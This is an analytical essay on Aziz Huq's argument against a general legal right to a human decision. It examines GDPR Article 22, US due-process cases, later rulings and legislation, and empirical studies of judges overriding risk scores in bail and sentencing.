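# Aziz Huq's Challenge to a Right to a Human Decision

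## What a right to a human decision is, and what Huq asks about it

A right to a human decision is a legal entitlement to have a person make, or at least review, a decision that a machine would otherwise make. It matters most where a government agency uses software to decide who gets housing aid, who waits for trial in jail or how long a sentence lasts. European data-protection law has contained some version of the right for decades, and American courts and legislators have moved toward one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked what could justify it. He complained that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely or given a clear reason for creating it.

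Huq asks why anyone should have a right to a human decision. The question is the same whether the right comes from a statute, a constitution or a treaty, and whatever the remedy for breaching it. Huq concludes that nothing supports a general right, and that people might do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," meaning a decision by a soundly built tool that respects due process, privacy and equality.

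One of the article's opening examples makes human review look like an obvious safeguard, and another shows that insisting on human judgment can lead to worse results. In the first, which Huq took from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one person looked into the result. In the second, Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and people choosing without it found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

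Huq considered only decisions in which the state gives an individual a benefit or imposes a burden. Private uses of algorithms, which range from Google's page ranking to stroke-risk calculators, are too varied for one straightforward analysis, and American law in this area mostly regulates government. More importantly, state decisions can deprive a person of liberty, freedom of movement or a basic income, so the case for a human decision should be strongest there. Huq's conclusion therefore covers matters such as welfare, bail and sentencing, but leaves open what banks and private employers owe the people they score.

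### How a tool turns past cases into predictions

These tools mostly use supervised learning, in which software fits a rule to past cases with recorded outcomes. Suppose a county wants to predict which defendants will miss their court dates if a judge releases them. Its analysts collect records of thousands of defendants whom judges released in earlier years. Each record contains facts the court knew at the time, such as age, charge and previous missed appearances, which together are x. It also contains a label for what happened next, "appeared" or "did not appear," which is y.

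A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts how it combines the facts until its outputs match the recorded labels as closely as it can. The result is a function, f(x), that takes the facts about a new defendant and returns either a category or a number, such as a 22 percent chance of missing court. If it returns a number, somebody has to pick the cutoff above which a defendant counts as high risk.

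These tools calculate their predictions in different ways. A neural network passes the facts through layers of simple calculations, while a "random forest" builds thousands of decision trees on random samples of the data and returns the majority answer. Huq compared the basic task to regression analysis, the standard statistical technique for relating one variable to others, and stressed that the result is a correlation. The county's tool might show that people who often move house miss more court dates without showing why. It also bases its forecast about one defendant on the behavior of other people, and it produces a score whether or not anyone has read the defendant's file.

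### The law Huq starts from

France legislated first, with a 1978 statute on computing and civil liberties that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that profiled the person. A further clause extended the ban to administrative decisions. In 1995 the European Union adopted the Data Protection Directive, whose Article 15 required member states to create a right against significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of a person.

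Neither law had much practical effect. Huq found only one German ruling that addressed Article 15, and that court held that credit scoring fell outside it. There is equally little record of the motives behind the laws. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traced Article 15 to a worry that automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq called this explanation a tautology because it restates the preference for human decisions without explaining it. His criticism is a little hasty, since a worry about who holds power is at least the beginning of a reason, but nobody in Huq's history developed that reason further.

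The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and binds companies and many public bodies directly. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

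The EU's data-protection working party interprets "solely" in Article 22 to mean that no human takes part in the decision, so a "meaningful" human review takes a decision outside the article. As Huq pointed out, the regulation has no test for the quality of that review. It is therefore unclear whether it would be enough for an official to glance at each score before approving it.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 22, so Huq looked for hints of such a right in the Constitution. The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants a jury, and if a judge may not take over the jury's role, presumably a machine may not either. Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty, property or certain benefits, usually requires some kind of hearing. Huq doubted that a "hearing" makes sense without a person to listen to the arguments or read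 them.

The closest thing to a ruling on the subject is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had seen a risk score from a tool called COMPAS before sentencing the defendant. The defendant objected that he had little chance to examine how the tool worked, and that it relied on data about groups and used gender. The court rejected the challenge, reasoning that COMPAS used public records and the defendant's own answers, which he had a chance to deny or explain. But it held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, so a judge who consults one needs other grounds for that conclusion. Huq wrote that the ruling also precludes fully automated bail decisions, but this is an extrapolation, because *Loomis* concerned sentencing.

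European and American law barely overlap on a right to a human decision. The GDPR excludes criminal investigations and heavily affects companies, while the hints of such a right in American law come mainly from criminal justice. Among the state decisions central to Huq's inquiry, the GDPR covers welfare but not criminal sentencing.

### Appeal, opt-out or exclusion

A right to a human decision could take quite different forms. In the mildest, a machine classifies everyone, and a person who objects to the result can appeal to a human, who may override it with a different decision. The Online Privacy Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in 2019, would have required a way to request human review of automated decisions that carried significant privacy harms.

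An opt-out takes effect earlier, because the person declines machine processing in advance and a human handles the case from the start. Huq read Article 22, on its face, as an opt-out. The law can also exclude machines from a type of decision regardless of what the person prefers, as the French statute did for judgments of conduct and the jury right arguably does for verdicts.

The form the right takes matters in practice. An appeal takes up an official's time only when somebody complains. An opt-out does little for people who don't know that a machine is about to classify them. Exclusion protects people who would never have thought to object, but it also binds those who would have preferred to let the software decide.

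### Why the right turns on timing

A right against decisions with no human element may protect nobody if read literally, because on Huq's account no such decisions exist. People choose what kind of model to build and, for a neural network, how many layers it has and how to connect them. They select the past cases the model learns from, clean the data, write the labels and adjust the settings when the results are poor.

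The data also record human conduct. Arrest records, for example, reflect the assumptions of the officers who made the arrests. People also have to maintain a tool once it is running. Even AutoML, a 2017 Google project in which one algorithm designed others, needed an engineer to guide part of the search.

If any human contribution at any stage satisfies the right, then every existing tool already satisfies it and the right adds nothing. Huq therefore argued that the right has content only as a demand for human judgment after the machine has classified a person. He likened this to the lawyer's distinction between rules and standards. A 50-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, with its content fixed before anyone gets into a car, while an order to drive reasonably is a standard, which acquires its content afterward, when somebody considers what a particular driver did. People who ask for a human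 decision want something like the judgment a standard requires, so it is "cold comfort," in Huq's phrase, that an engineer once calibrated the machine.

This puts the burden on defenders of the right to explain why human judgment must come at the end. They cannot simply object that a machine decision lacks human judgment, since plenty of it went into the tool. Without an explanation, Huq warned, the right comes down to "something like an aesthetic preference."

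The argument succeeds against the literal version of the right, but requiring human judgment to come "after" the classification seems slightly too narrow. The engineers who built the background check never considered Catherine Taylor, and she could object to that more than to how early they did their work. A caseworker might interview an applicant and record an assessment, which the software then weighs along with everything else. That caseworker would have exercised judgment on the applicant's case before the classification.

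The formula also fits opt-outs badly, because a person who opts out in advance never gets a classification for a human to reconsider. At one point Huq described a human stepping in either after the algorithm has finished or "by eliminating the machine entirely," but the definition at the end of the discussion omits the second possibility. This matters because evidence about officials who override scores bears directly on appeals and much less directly on a rule that keeps machines out. It seems safer to define a machine decision as one in which no human exercises judgment on the particular person's case, and to treat timing as a good but imperfect sign of that.

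Huq qualified the premise that humans shape algorithms, expecting it to hold for most algorithms for perhaps twenty years. If software came to choose its own designs and data, a literal right to a human decision would regain some meaning, and a person subject to the software's decisions would still want to know whether anyone had to look at their case. Huq also left open what a human reviewer should do. The reviewer might reconsider the decision on its merits or only check that the procedure ran properly, and Article 22 does not specify which.

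### The law as of December 2026

Article 22 has more force now than when Huq wrote. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, after a lender had rejected a loan applicant based on the agency's information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit scoring can therefore fall within Article 22, although the German court had placed it outside the old directive. The court also treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so it is closer to exclusion than to Huq's opt-out.

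The original Article 22 still stands, but its prohibition may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the package would change Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make fully automated decisions. A company could use the contract exception even where a human could have decided. A draft that circulated among member states early in 2026 appeared to drop the restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council, which represents those states, agreed its negotiating position in October, but as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), three-way talks have to wait until the European Parliament agrees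 its own.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the country's copy of Article 22 and limits the general restriction on fully automated decisions to those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organization may fully automate other significant decisions if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. British law has moved from restricting automated decisions toward letting people appeal them, and Huq's timing argument fits that form of the right best.

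Huq sorted the possible justifications for a right to a human decision into four groups: the accuracy of decisions across the whole population, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the effects on society.

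## Does human review reduce errors?

The most obvious reason to want a human decision is that a person might catch the machine's mistakes. Huq's example is Catherine Taylor, who he says lost housing aid because of a faulty background check. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas described milder facts in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), which dismissed her later lawsuit against the screening company.

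In April 2010 Catherine Taylor and her husband reached the top of a waiting list for rent vouchers and met Wanda Taylor, an unrelated housing authority employee. Tenant Tracker's report listed five criminal-record entries under Catherine Taylor's birth date. Two belonged to a "Chantel Taylor" in Florida, and Wanda Taylor immediately doubted that this was the same woman. The other three belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who had "Troy" tattooed on her left ankle. Wanda Taylor looked at the applicant's ankle and wrote "no tattoo" in the margin. The authority approved the couple the same day. They did not receive a voucher because Catherine Taylor had found a job and the family now earned too much. In *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc.* (2013), the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit because a brief episode of frustration was not actual damage.

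No machine ever refused the applicant housing aid. The case still shows human review at its best, because a quick check turned up a fact missing from the database. But Wanda Taylor made that check before there was any decision to appeal, and she was confirming an identity, which is much easier than judging whether a forecast about somebody's future is wrong.

### The argument against a human backstop

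Huq's reply starts with what the law guarantees. American courts describe due process as a way to reduce the risk of error, but the Supreme Court has left open whether a prisoner's actual innocence is enough for a constitutional claim. Likewise, the law uses the "reasonable doubt" standard even though juries will convict some innocent people under it. On this view, a system is adequate if it keeps errors across all its cases to an acceptable level, so a mistake about Taylor doesn't establish that the system that screened her was flawed.

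Huq then compared machines with people, but only on tasks that both can do, mainly predictions in large numbers of similar cases. He left out questions of causation and morality. He argued that, on the tasks he compared, a good tool will often produce fewer wrongful denials and fewer wrongful grants than most officials would.

If that is right, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix than one might expect and many chances to make new ones. The reviewer isn't told which cases the machine got wrong, so any reversal may overturn a correct refusal.

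Huq also argued that appeals don't separate the applicants who deserve to win from those who don't. Both groups have a reason to appeal, and he expected wealth, knowledge and social class to predict better than merit who does. The reviewer then hears a mixture of true and false stories and has no easy way to tell them apart. Limiting appeals to people who narrowly missed the cutoff would save money but wouldn't solve this problem. Huq based this point on the economic theory of signaling and offered no figures on who appeals, so it is the least tested part of his argument.

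Huq's last point is that the law often lists in advance the facts that count in decisions such as benefits eligibility, so an applicant can't change the result by bringing up some other fact. He thought that even a loose standard like "dangerousness" may turn into narrower rules after officials have applied it thousands of times.

This is right about new kinds of reasons, but Taylor's reason wasn't new. Criminal history already counted, and the history in her file belonged to other women. A rule can settle which facts matter without ensuring that the file records them correctly, and Huq noted that agencies may have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for letting a human override an algorithm when errors in the data or unusual features of a case make its output unreliable.

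### How appeals can add errors

A fairly competent reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose, in an example that is not Huq's, that 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 8,000 are eligible. The machine wrongly refuses 400 eligible people and wrongly accepts 100 ineligible ones, making 500 errors in all. It correctly refuses the other 1,900 ineligible people.

Half of the people refused file an appeal, so the reviewer sees 200 wrongful denials and 950 correct ones. The reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrongful denials, fixing 160 errors, and 20 percent of the correct ones, making 190 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 500 to 530.

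This reviewer is right about 80 percent of the people in each group. But correct denials outnumber wrongful ones by almost five to one, so a 20 percent error rate on the correct denials creates more errors than an 80 percent success rate on the wrongful ones removes. If only 20 percent of those who were correctly denied file appeals, the reviewer sees 380 of them and makes 76 new errors, and the total number of errors falls to 416.

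| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Half of everyone refused appeals | 240 | 290 | 530 |
| Half of the wrongly refused and 20% of the correctly refused appeal | 240 | 176 | 416 |

In general, let W be the number of wrongful denials and C the number of correct denials. For each group, let *a* be the share who appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Review lowers the total number of errors when

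*a*(W) × *r*(W) × W > *a*(C) × *r*(C) × C

The left side counts errors fixed and the right side counts errors made. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal, this reviewer fixes as many errors as they make when about 42 percent of the correctly refused people also appeal. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is wrong about fewer of the people who appeal than the machine was. When half of everyone refused appealed, the machine had been wrong about 200 of those 1,150 people, and the reviewer was wrong about 230.

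These totals treat a wrongful denial and a wrongful grant as equally bad. If a wrongful denial is worse, review can be worthwhile even when it raises the total number of errors. In the version that ends with 530 errors, appeals correct 160 wrongful denials but add 190 wrongful grants. Ignoring the reviewer's salary, review is still worthwhile there if a wrongful denial is at least about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant (190 ÷ 160).

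That test doesn't seem hard to pass. Huq used the reasonable-doubt standard to show that law tolerates error, but the standard gives much more weight to one kind of error, accepting extra wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Huq was also right, though, that people who favor appeals tend to forget the harm wrongful grants can do. Wrongly granting bail might lead to a violent crime. Where vouchers are scarce, as in Taylor's town, a wrongful grant can leave an eligible family waiting, so it may be about as bad as a wrongful denial.

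### The evidence Huq had

Huq based his claim that machines predict better than people partly on a 2018 study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In any such study, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, that Kleinberg's team addressed this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. The defendants whom lenient judges released showed what similar defendants jailed by stricter judges might have done.

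In the team's simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent.

Huq expressed doubts about this study in a footnote. The benefit to society, he argued, depends on how everyone else in the criminal justice system responds to a more accurate tool, and he saw no clear reason to think they would use coercion less often or more wisely. The study is also limited because it compared an algorithm with judges working without one, so it provides little evidence about judges who review an algorithm's output.

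In a 2024 reanalysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, Ashesh Rambachan reached a narrower conclusion. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made those mistakes was an improvement, but whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighs the harms.

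Huq's evidence on overrides came from probation and parole work. A 2018 study of a widely used risk tool found that its overall accuracy fell when probation officers overrode it, and a 2016 study of officers supervising people after federal convictions found much the same. A 2005 meta-analysis of research on sex offenders found that statistical predictions were the most accurate available. Huq concluded from these studies that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates." That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few studies in one field. The officers were also adjusting scores using their own professional judgment, whereas a person who appeals may bring new evidence.

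Huq used federal sentencing as an example. The federal guidelines set a recommended range of sentences from facts about the crime and the defendant's record, and he treated them as a very simple algorithm. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more room to depart from them. A study by the legal scholar Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities had grown.

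The analogy is flawed because disparity and error are different things. Suppose two people commit identical crimes and the right sentence for each is five years. Under mandatory guidelines, both get seven. Once the guidelines are advisory, one judge chooses five years and another stays at seven. The disparity between the sentences has grown from zero to two years, but the number of wrong sentences has fallen from two to one.

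When identical cases receive different sentences, at least one sentence must be wrong, but that doesn't show that the old uniform sentences were more accurate. Nor can a sentence be checked against a later outcome, the way a forecast of a missed court date can. Huq conceded part of this in another footnote, writing that disparities alone don't demonstrate a flawed system and that calling a disparity unwarranted requires a view about why the state punishes. The growth in racial gaps between otherwise similar defendants is harder to dismiss. But *Booker* gave judges more discretion in every case, so it is weak evidence about a right that lets one person challenge one result.

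### Later studies of judges who override scores

The best evidence on overrides appeared after Huq's article, and much of it supports him. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and could override it. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, such as missing court or getting arrested again, so the study had a fairly clear standard for a good decision.

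A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 70 percent with the lowest scores had been released. Because some of those people had stayed in jail, the researchers looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges among defendants below a given score, and projected the trend to the point where everyone below that score was released.

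Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by flipping a coin. With release rates held fixed, every extra person who was released and broke the rules meant one more person in jail who would have followed them.

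The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The sample included only 62 judges, but the finding matters for a general right to a human decision because people who invoke it can't choose their judge.

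Randomized trials have so far supported Huq's argument less. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight facts about criminal history that US courts use before trial. In the first field trial, which covered 1,891 cases in Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether the judge saw the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the data, found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the score made no significant difference to error rates.

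The same trial undercuts Huq's premise that machines predict better. The score's recommendations alone misclassified more defendants than the judge did without the score, and they called for cash bail too readily. Researchers built Kleinberg's powerful algorithm for a simulation, while most tools in American courts are simple point systems. An algorithm like Kleinberg's could therefore usually err less than judges even if the tools courts use do not.

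In a larger trial in Utah, judges often disregarded these scores. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they didn't see the score, and in 46.1 percent when they did. Among only the cases where the score recommended release without cash bail, the rates were about 80 and 72 percent. The raw figures can't show whether the judges or the scores were right, because nobody observes how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved without it.

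Both trials tested the effect of giving judges a score. Huq's argument concerns the effect of adding a human reviewer to a machine that decides alone, and neither trial included a group in which a machine decided alone.

Overrides can also move errors from one group to another. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. It also reports the opposite effect in Pennsylvania, where people who screened child-neglect calls narrowed a tool's racial gap by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations.

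### Reviewers who stop checking

A reviewer may also fail by agreeing with every decision the machine makes. This can result from automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. In the example of the 10,000 applicants, a reviewer with severe automation bias would reverse no decisions, and the total would stay at 500 errors. Appeals would then waste time without affecting accuracy.

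It is unsettled how common automation bias is. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a 2012 review of 74 papers that found it in many fields. The paper also describes three Dutch experiments from 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 participants in all. In the first, participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Some were told that a numerical prediction about each teacher came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. In the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm, perhaps because a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm had just been in the news.

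Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance among American judges, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool shrank over time. Scores can still sway close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because a judge who follows a recommendation can cite it if the defendant reoffends.

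Human review may work differently in welfare offices than in courtrooms. Kazim and Tomlinson report that automation bias is more likely when people must divide their attention among several tasks or when the machine's output is hard to verify, and that it can affect even people who don't much trust the machine. A caseworker with a stack of appeals and a complicated score to check is more likely to face these conditions than a judge is.

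### If reviewers are unreliable, what follows?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green accepts much of this evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Green found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. The policies also make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its mistakes onto the front-line worker who was supposed to catch them.

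Huq saw poor human review as a reason to improve the machine, but Green sees it as a reason to ask whether the agency should use one at all. Under Green's proposal, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the task, produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, and have the public review and approve its case. Green, citing Huq, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, but holds that decisions involving ethics and context still need human judgment.

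Huq's argument depends on the machine being better than the official it replaces, and the Wisconsin results show that a tool already in use may not be. Green's proposal differs in practice by putting the burden of proof on the court. A court that wanted to use the Public Safety Assessment would first have to show that it improved judges' decisions, and the Wisconsin trial would have made that very hard.

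## Dignity, reasons and being treated as an individual

Many people would object to letting a machine decide who goes to jail even if it made fewer mistakes than any official could. They might think that a person deserves to face another person, that the state owes that person a reason, or that nobody should lose their liberty because of what similar people did. Huq considered these objections but accepted none of them as the basis for a general right to a human decision.

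### Facing an official or facing a score

American courts sometimes treat taking part in a decision as valuable even if it won't change the result. Huq asked how far the law protects this interest. He reasoned that the interest probably matters little if the law doesn't protect it in comparable situations and nobody seriously objects. His clearest example was the Sixth Amendment, which lets criminal defendants represent themselves even if they do no better that way. But defendants usually act through a lawyer, so Huq concluded that the amendment protects the choice of who speaks for them more than personal involvement. That doesn't settle much, because a defendant who hires a lawyer still expects somebody to listen to the lawyer.

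Huq's argument about dignity is stronger. In a crowded welfare office or courtroom, an official may judge an applicant in minutes, discuss their failings in front of strangers, and be prejudiced against them or simply dislike them. A machine's impersonal treatment might be easier to bear. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend automation on related grounds. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality as the absence of domination and hierarchy, and they argue that automation helps by removing the need for officials' discretion. Without that discretion, applicants have no reason to seek a caseworker's goodwill.

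In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), the international lawyer Yuval Shany independently reaches the opposite conclusion from Huq. Shany argues that algorithms reduce a person with feelings and aspirations to a set of data, and that living under a machine's authority with no real part in decisions about one's own life may be humiliating. Shany proposes a human right to a human decision in matters such as immigration, welfare, employment and medical treatment. Parking tickets could stay automated if people had an effective way to appeal them.

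In an earlier essay, *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany traced the right through laws and treaties well beyond Europe, including a 2021 Chinese statute and an African Union convention that came into force in 2023. The spread of these laws suggests that the right appeals to many governments, but it doesn't show that they have a good reason for it, which was Huq's complaint.

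Neither Huq nor Shany offers data on which experience people find more humiliating, and it probably varies from person to person. Shany's proposal sensibly starts from each person's choice. People could opt out of a machine decision or challenge it before a human, and those who clearly preferred the machine could usually keep it. Huq's point about the hurried official is a good argument against making everyone see a human, but a much weaker one against allowing appeals to a human, since anyone who dreads the interview can choose not to appeal.

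Shany makes an exception for criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, where consent to a machine wouldn't be enough. A defendant who prefers the machine has little basis for claiming humiliation, so the argument in these cases has to rest on society's interest in human involvement. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more pessimistic and concludes that the right has failed to protect dignity or serve its other purposes. Adams-Prassl wants the law to support human agency in ways that don't rely only on a human in the loop.

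### A preference that may fade

Huq doubted that wanting a human is enough to create a right. He argued that another program may explain a complex tool's output better than an official can, in which case the demand for a human rests on the aesthetic preference he had warned of rather than a need for explanation. He added that children who grow up with machine decisions may find them ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which discusses Huq approvingly, also suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by artificial intelligence. On Shany's side, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* concedes that not every personal preference deserves to become a right.

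Experiments confirm that people often think machine decisions are less fair, but the reasons they give don't seem to be aesthetic. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomized experiment with 1,654 people in an organization, all on personnel decisions. People rated an algorithm's decision as less fair than an identical one by a human because they assumed the algorithm had ignored context and anything hard to put into numbers.

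Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found a similar gap between human and AI judges in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). It narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The gap had more to do with doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the parties had a chance to speak. Hidalgo's experiments in *How Humans Judge Machines* randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either a machine's action or a human's. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

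These findings partly support Huq's argument. If people object because they think a machine overlooks things, the objection may well fade as machines improve, as he predicted. But "this tool didn't consider my circumstances" is a factual complaint, and sometimes a correct one, so he was wrong to compare it to a matter of taste. The findings also give little support to the idea that people want a human to decide mainly for the sake of dignity.

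### Who may judge and who may forgive

The legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan offered a reason for participation that doesn't depend on what people prefer. As Huq describes Allan's view, people who take part in legal proceedings exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and the law's claim to their allegiance rests on this. Huq admitted in a footnote that he might not have a complete response. Examples from existing law can't refute a claim about what makes the state legitimate, and Huq had no full theory of legitimacy of his own. He said only that he didn't find Allan's idea compelling.

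This concession is significant, though it appears only in a footnote. If Allan is right, a state that stopped listening to the people it judges would lose some of its authority over them, however accurate its decisions. But Allan was writing in 1998 about fair procedure in general. To derive a right to a human decision from that argument, one must also show that people who submit evidence to a program aren't taking part in the decision.

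In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make an argument that could fill this gap, though they published it a year before Huq's article and so weren't answering him. They say it matters that the people who judge could one day be judged themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who votes to convict could later be a defendant, so a verdict is a form of self-rule. Software can't go to prison, and they suggest that courts will be ready for robot jurors when they also have robot defendants.

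Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if jurors are careful because they can imagine themselves on trial, a court might get equally careful decisions from a well-tested machine. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the end is self-rule. A more practical problem with the role-reversibility argument is that it fits juries much better than welfare offices. A caseworker with a secure salary may never need housing aid, while the legislators who wrote the eligibility formula are in principle as subject to it as anyone else. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep juries than to let people appeal a benefits decision.

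A person might also want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, which Huq understood as an official's use of discretion to soften a lawful penalty. He answered that nobody is entitled to mercy, that it has become rare even in criminal justice, and that algorithms are a strange place to start reviving it. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) tried to strengthen their earlier argument by connecting it to mercy. They hold that a humane legal system depends on mercy, that judges who could themselves be judged are better placed to show it, and that it can't be automated even in principle. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez was more cautious in a 2026 lecture, arguing that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice because it is by definition undeserved and legal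 rules can't fully explain it.

Huq's answer is too quick, because although no prisoner has a right to a pardon, a prisoner can have a right to ask for one and to have somebody with the power to grant it read the request. Huq noted that an official can sometimes show mercy even after an algorithm has decided. A right to ask for mercy would work much like an appeal, except that the official wouldn't be looking for a mistake. Such a right makes sense in sentencing, where officials have discretion to be lenient. It makes less sense for housing vouchers, because a caseworker who ignores the income limit out of pity may give away a voucher that another family qualified for.

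In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly to treating machines as better versions of human decision-makers. They criticize scholars such as Cass Sunstein, who see algorithms as a cure for inconsistent human judgment, and argue that machines and humans make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Machines favor whatever is easy to count, and databases record what people did without recording why. A court file might show two missed hearings but not the hospital stay that explains them. Decisions about people also involve emotional and moral considerations that, in their view, algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to.

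The point about counting has weakened more than the one about morality, because a language model can read a letter about a hospital stay, which a simple risk score can't. Solove and Matsumi are closer to Huq on morality than they first appear, because he left moral reasoning out of his comparison between machines and people. Their main disagreement is over how many state decisions involve only prediction. Bail decisions come close where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but in sentencing a judge also has to decide what the defendant deserves.

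### Reasons settled in advance

People often complain that nobody can tell why an algorithm reached its result. Huq set aside the part of this problem that comes from trade secrets, because the law also lets companies restrict what their employees may reveal. The harder part is that a neural network develops its rule during training, so reading its code does little to explain why one defendant scored high. Huq pointed out that investigators can partly get around this by changing one fact at a time to see when the result flips, or by building a simpler model that approximates the complicated one. Designers can also start with a model that is easier to interpret.

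Huq then compared machine opacity with human opacity. Scientists have no accepted theory of how the brain produces decisions, and people often can't explain their own. Courts manage anyway, using elaborate rules to test what witnesses say. Huq saw no stable difference between the two kinds of opacity, so he thought a right to a human decision couldn't be based on such a difference.

This comparison leaves out what a refused applicant usually wants to know, which is the ground for the refusal rather than how the caseworker's brain works. The applicant wants the ground, such as unreported income, so that they can show it is false. Even if the caseworker had a hidden motive, a court can still check whether the evidence supports the stated ground.

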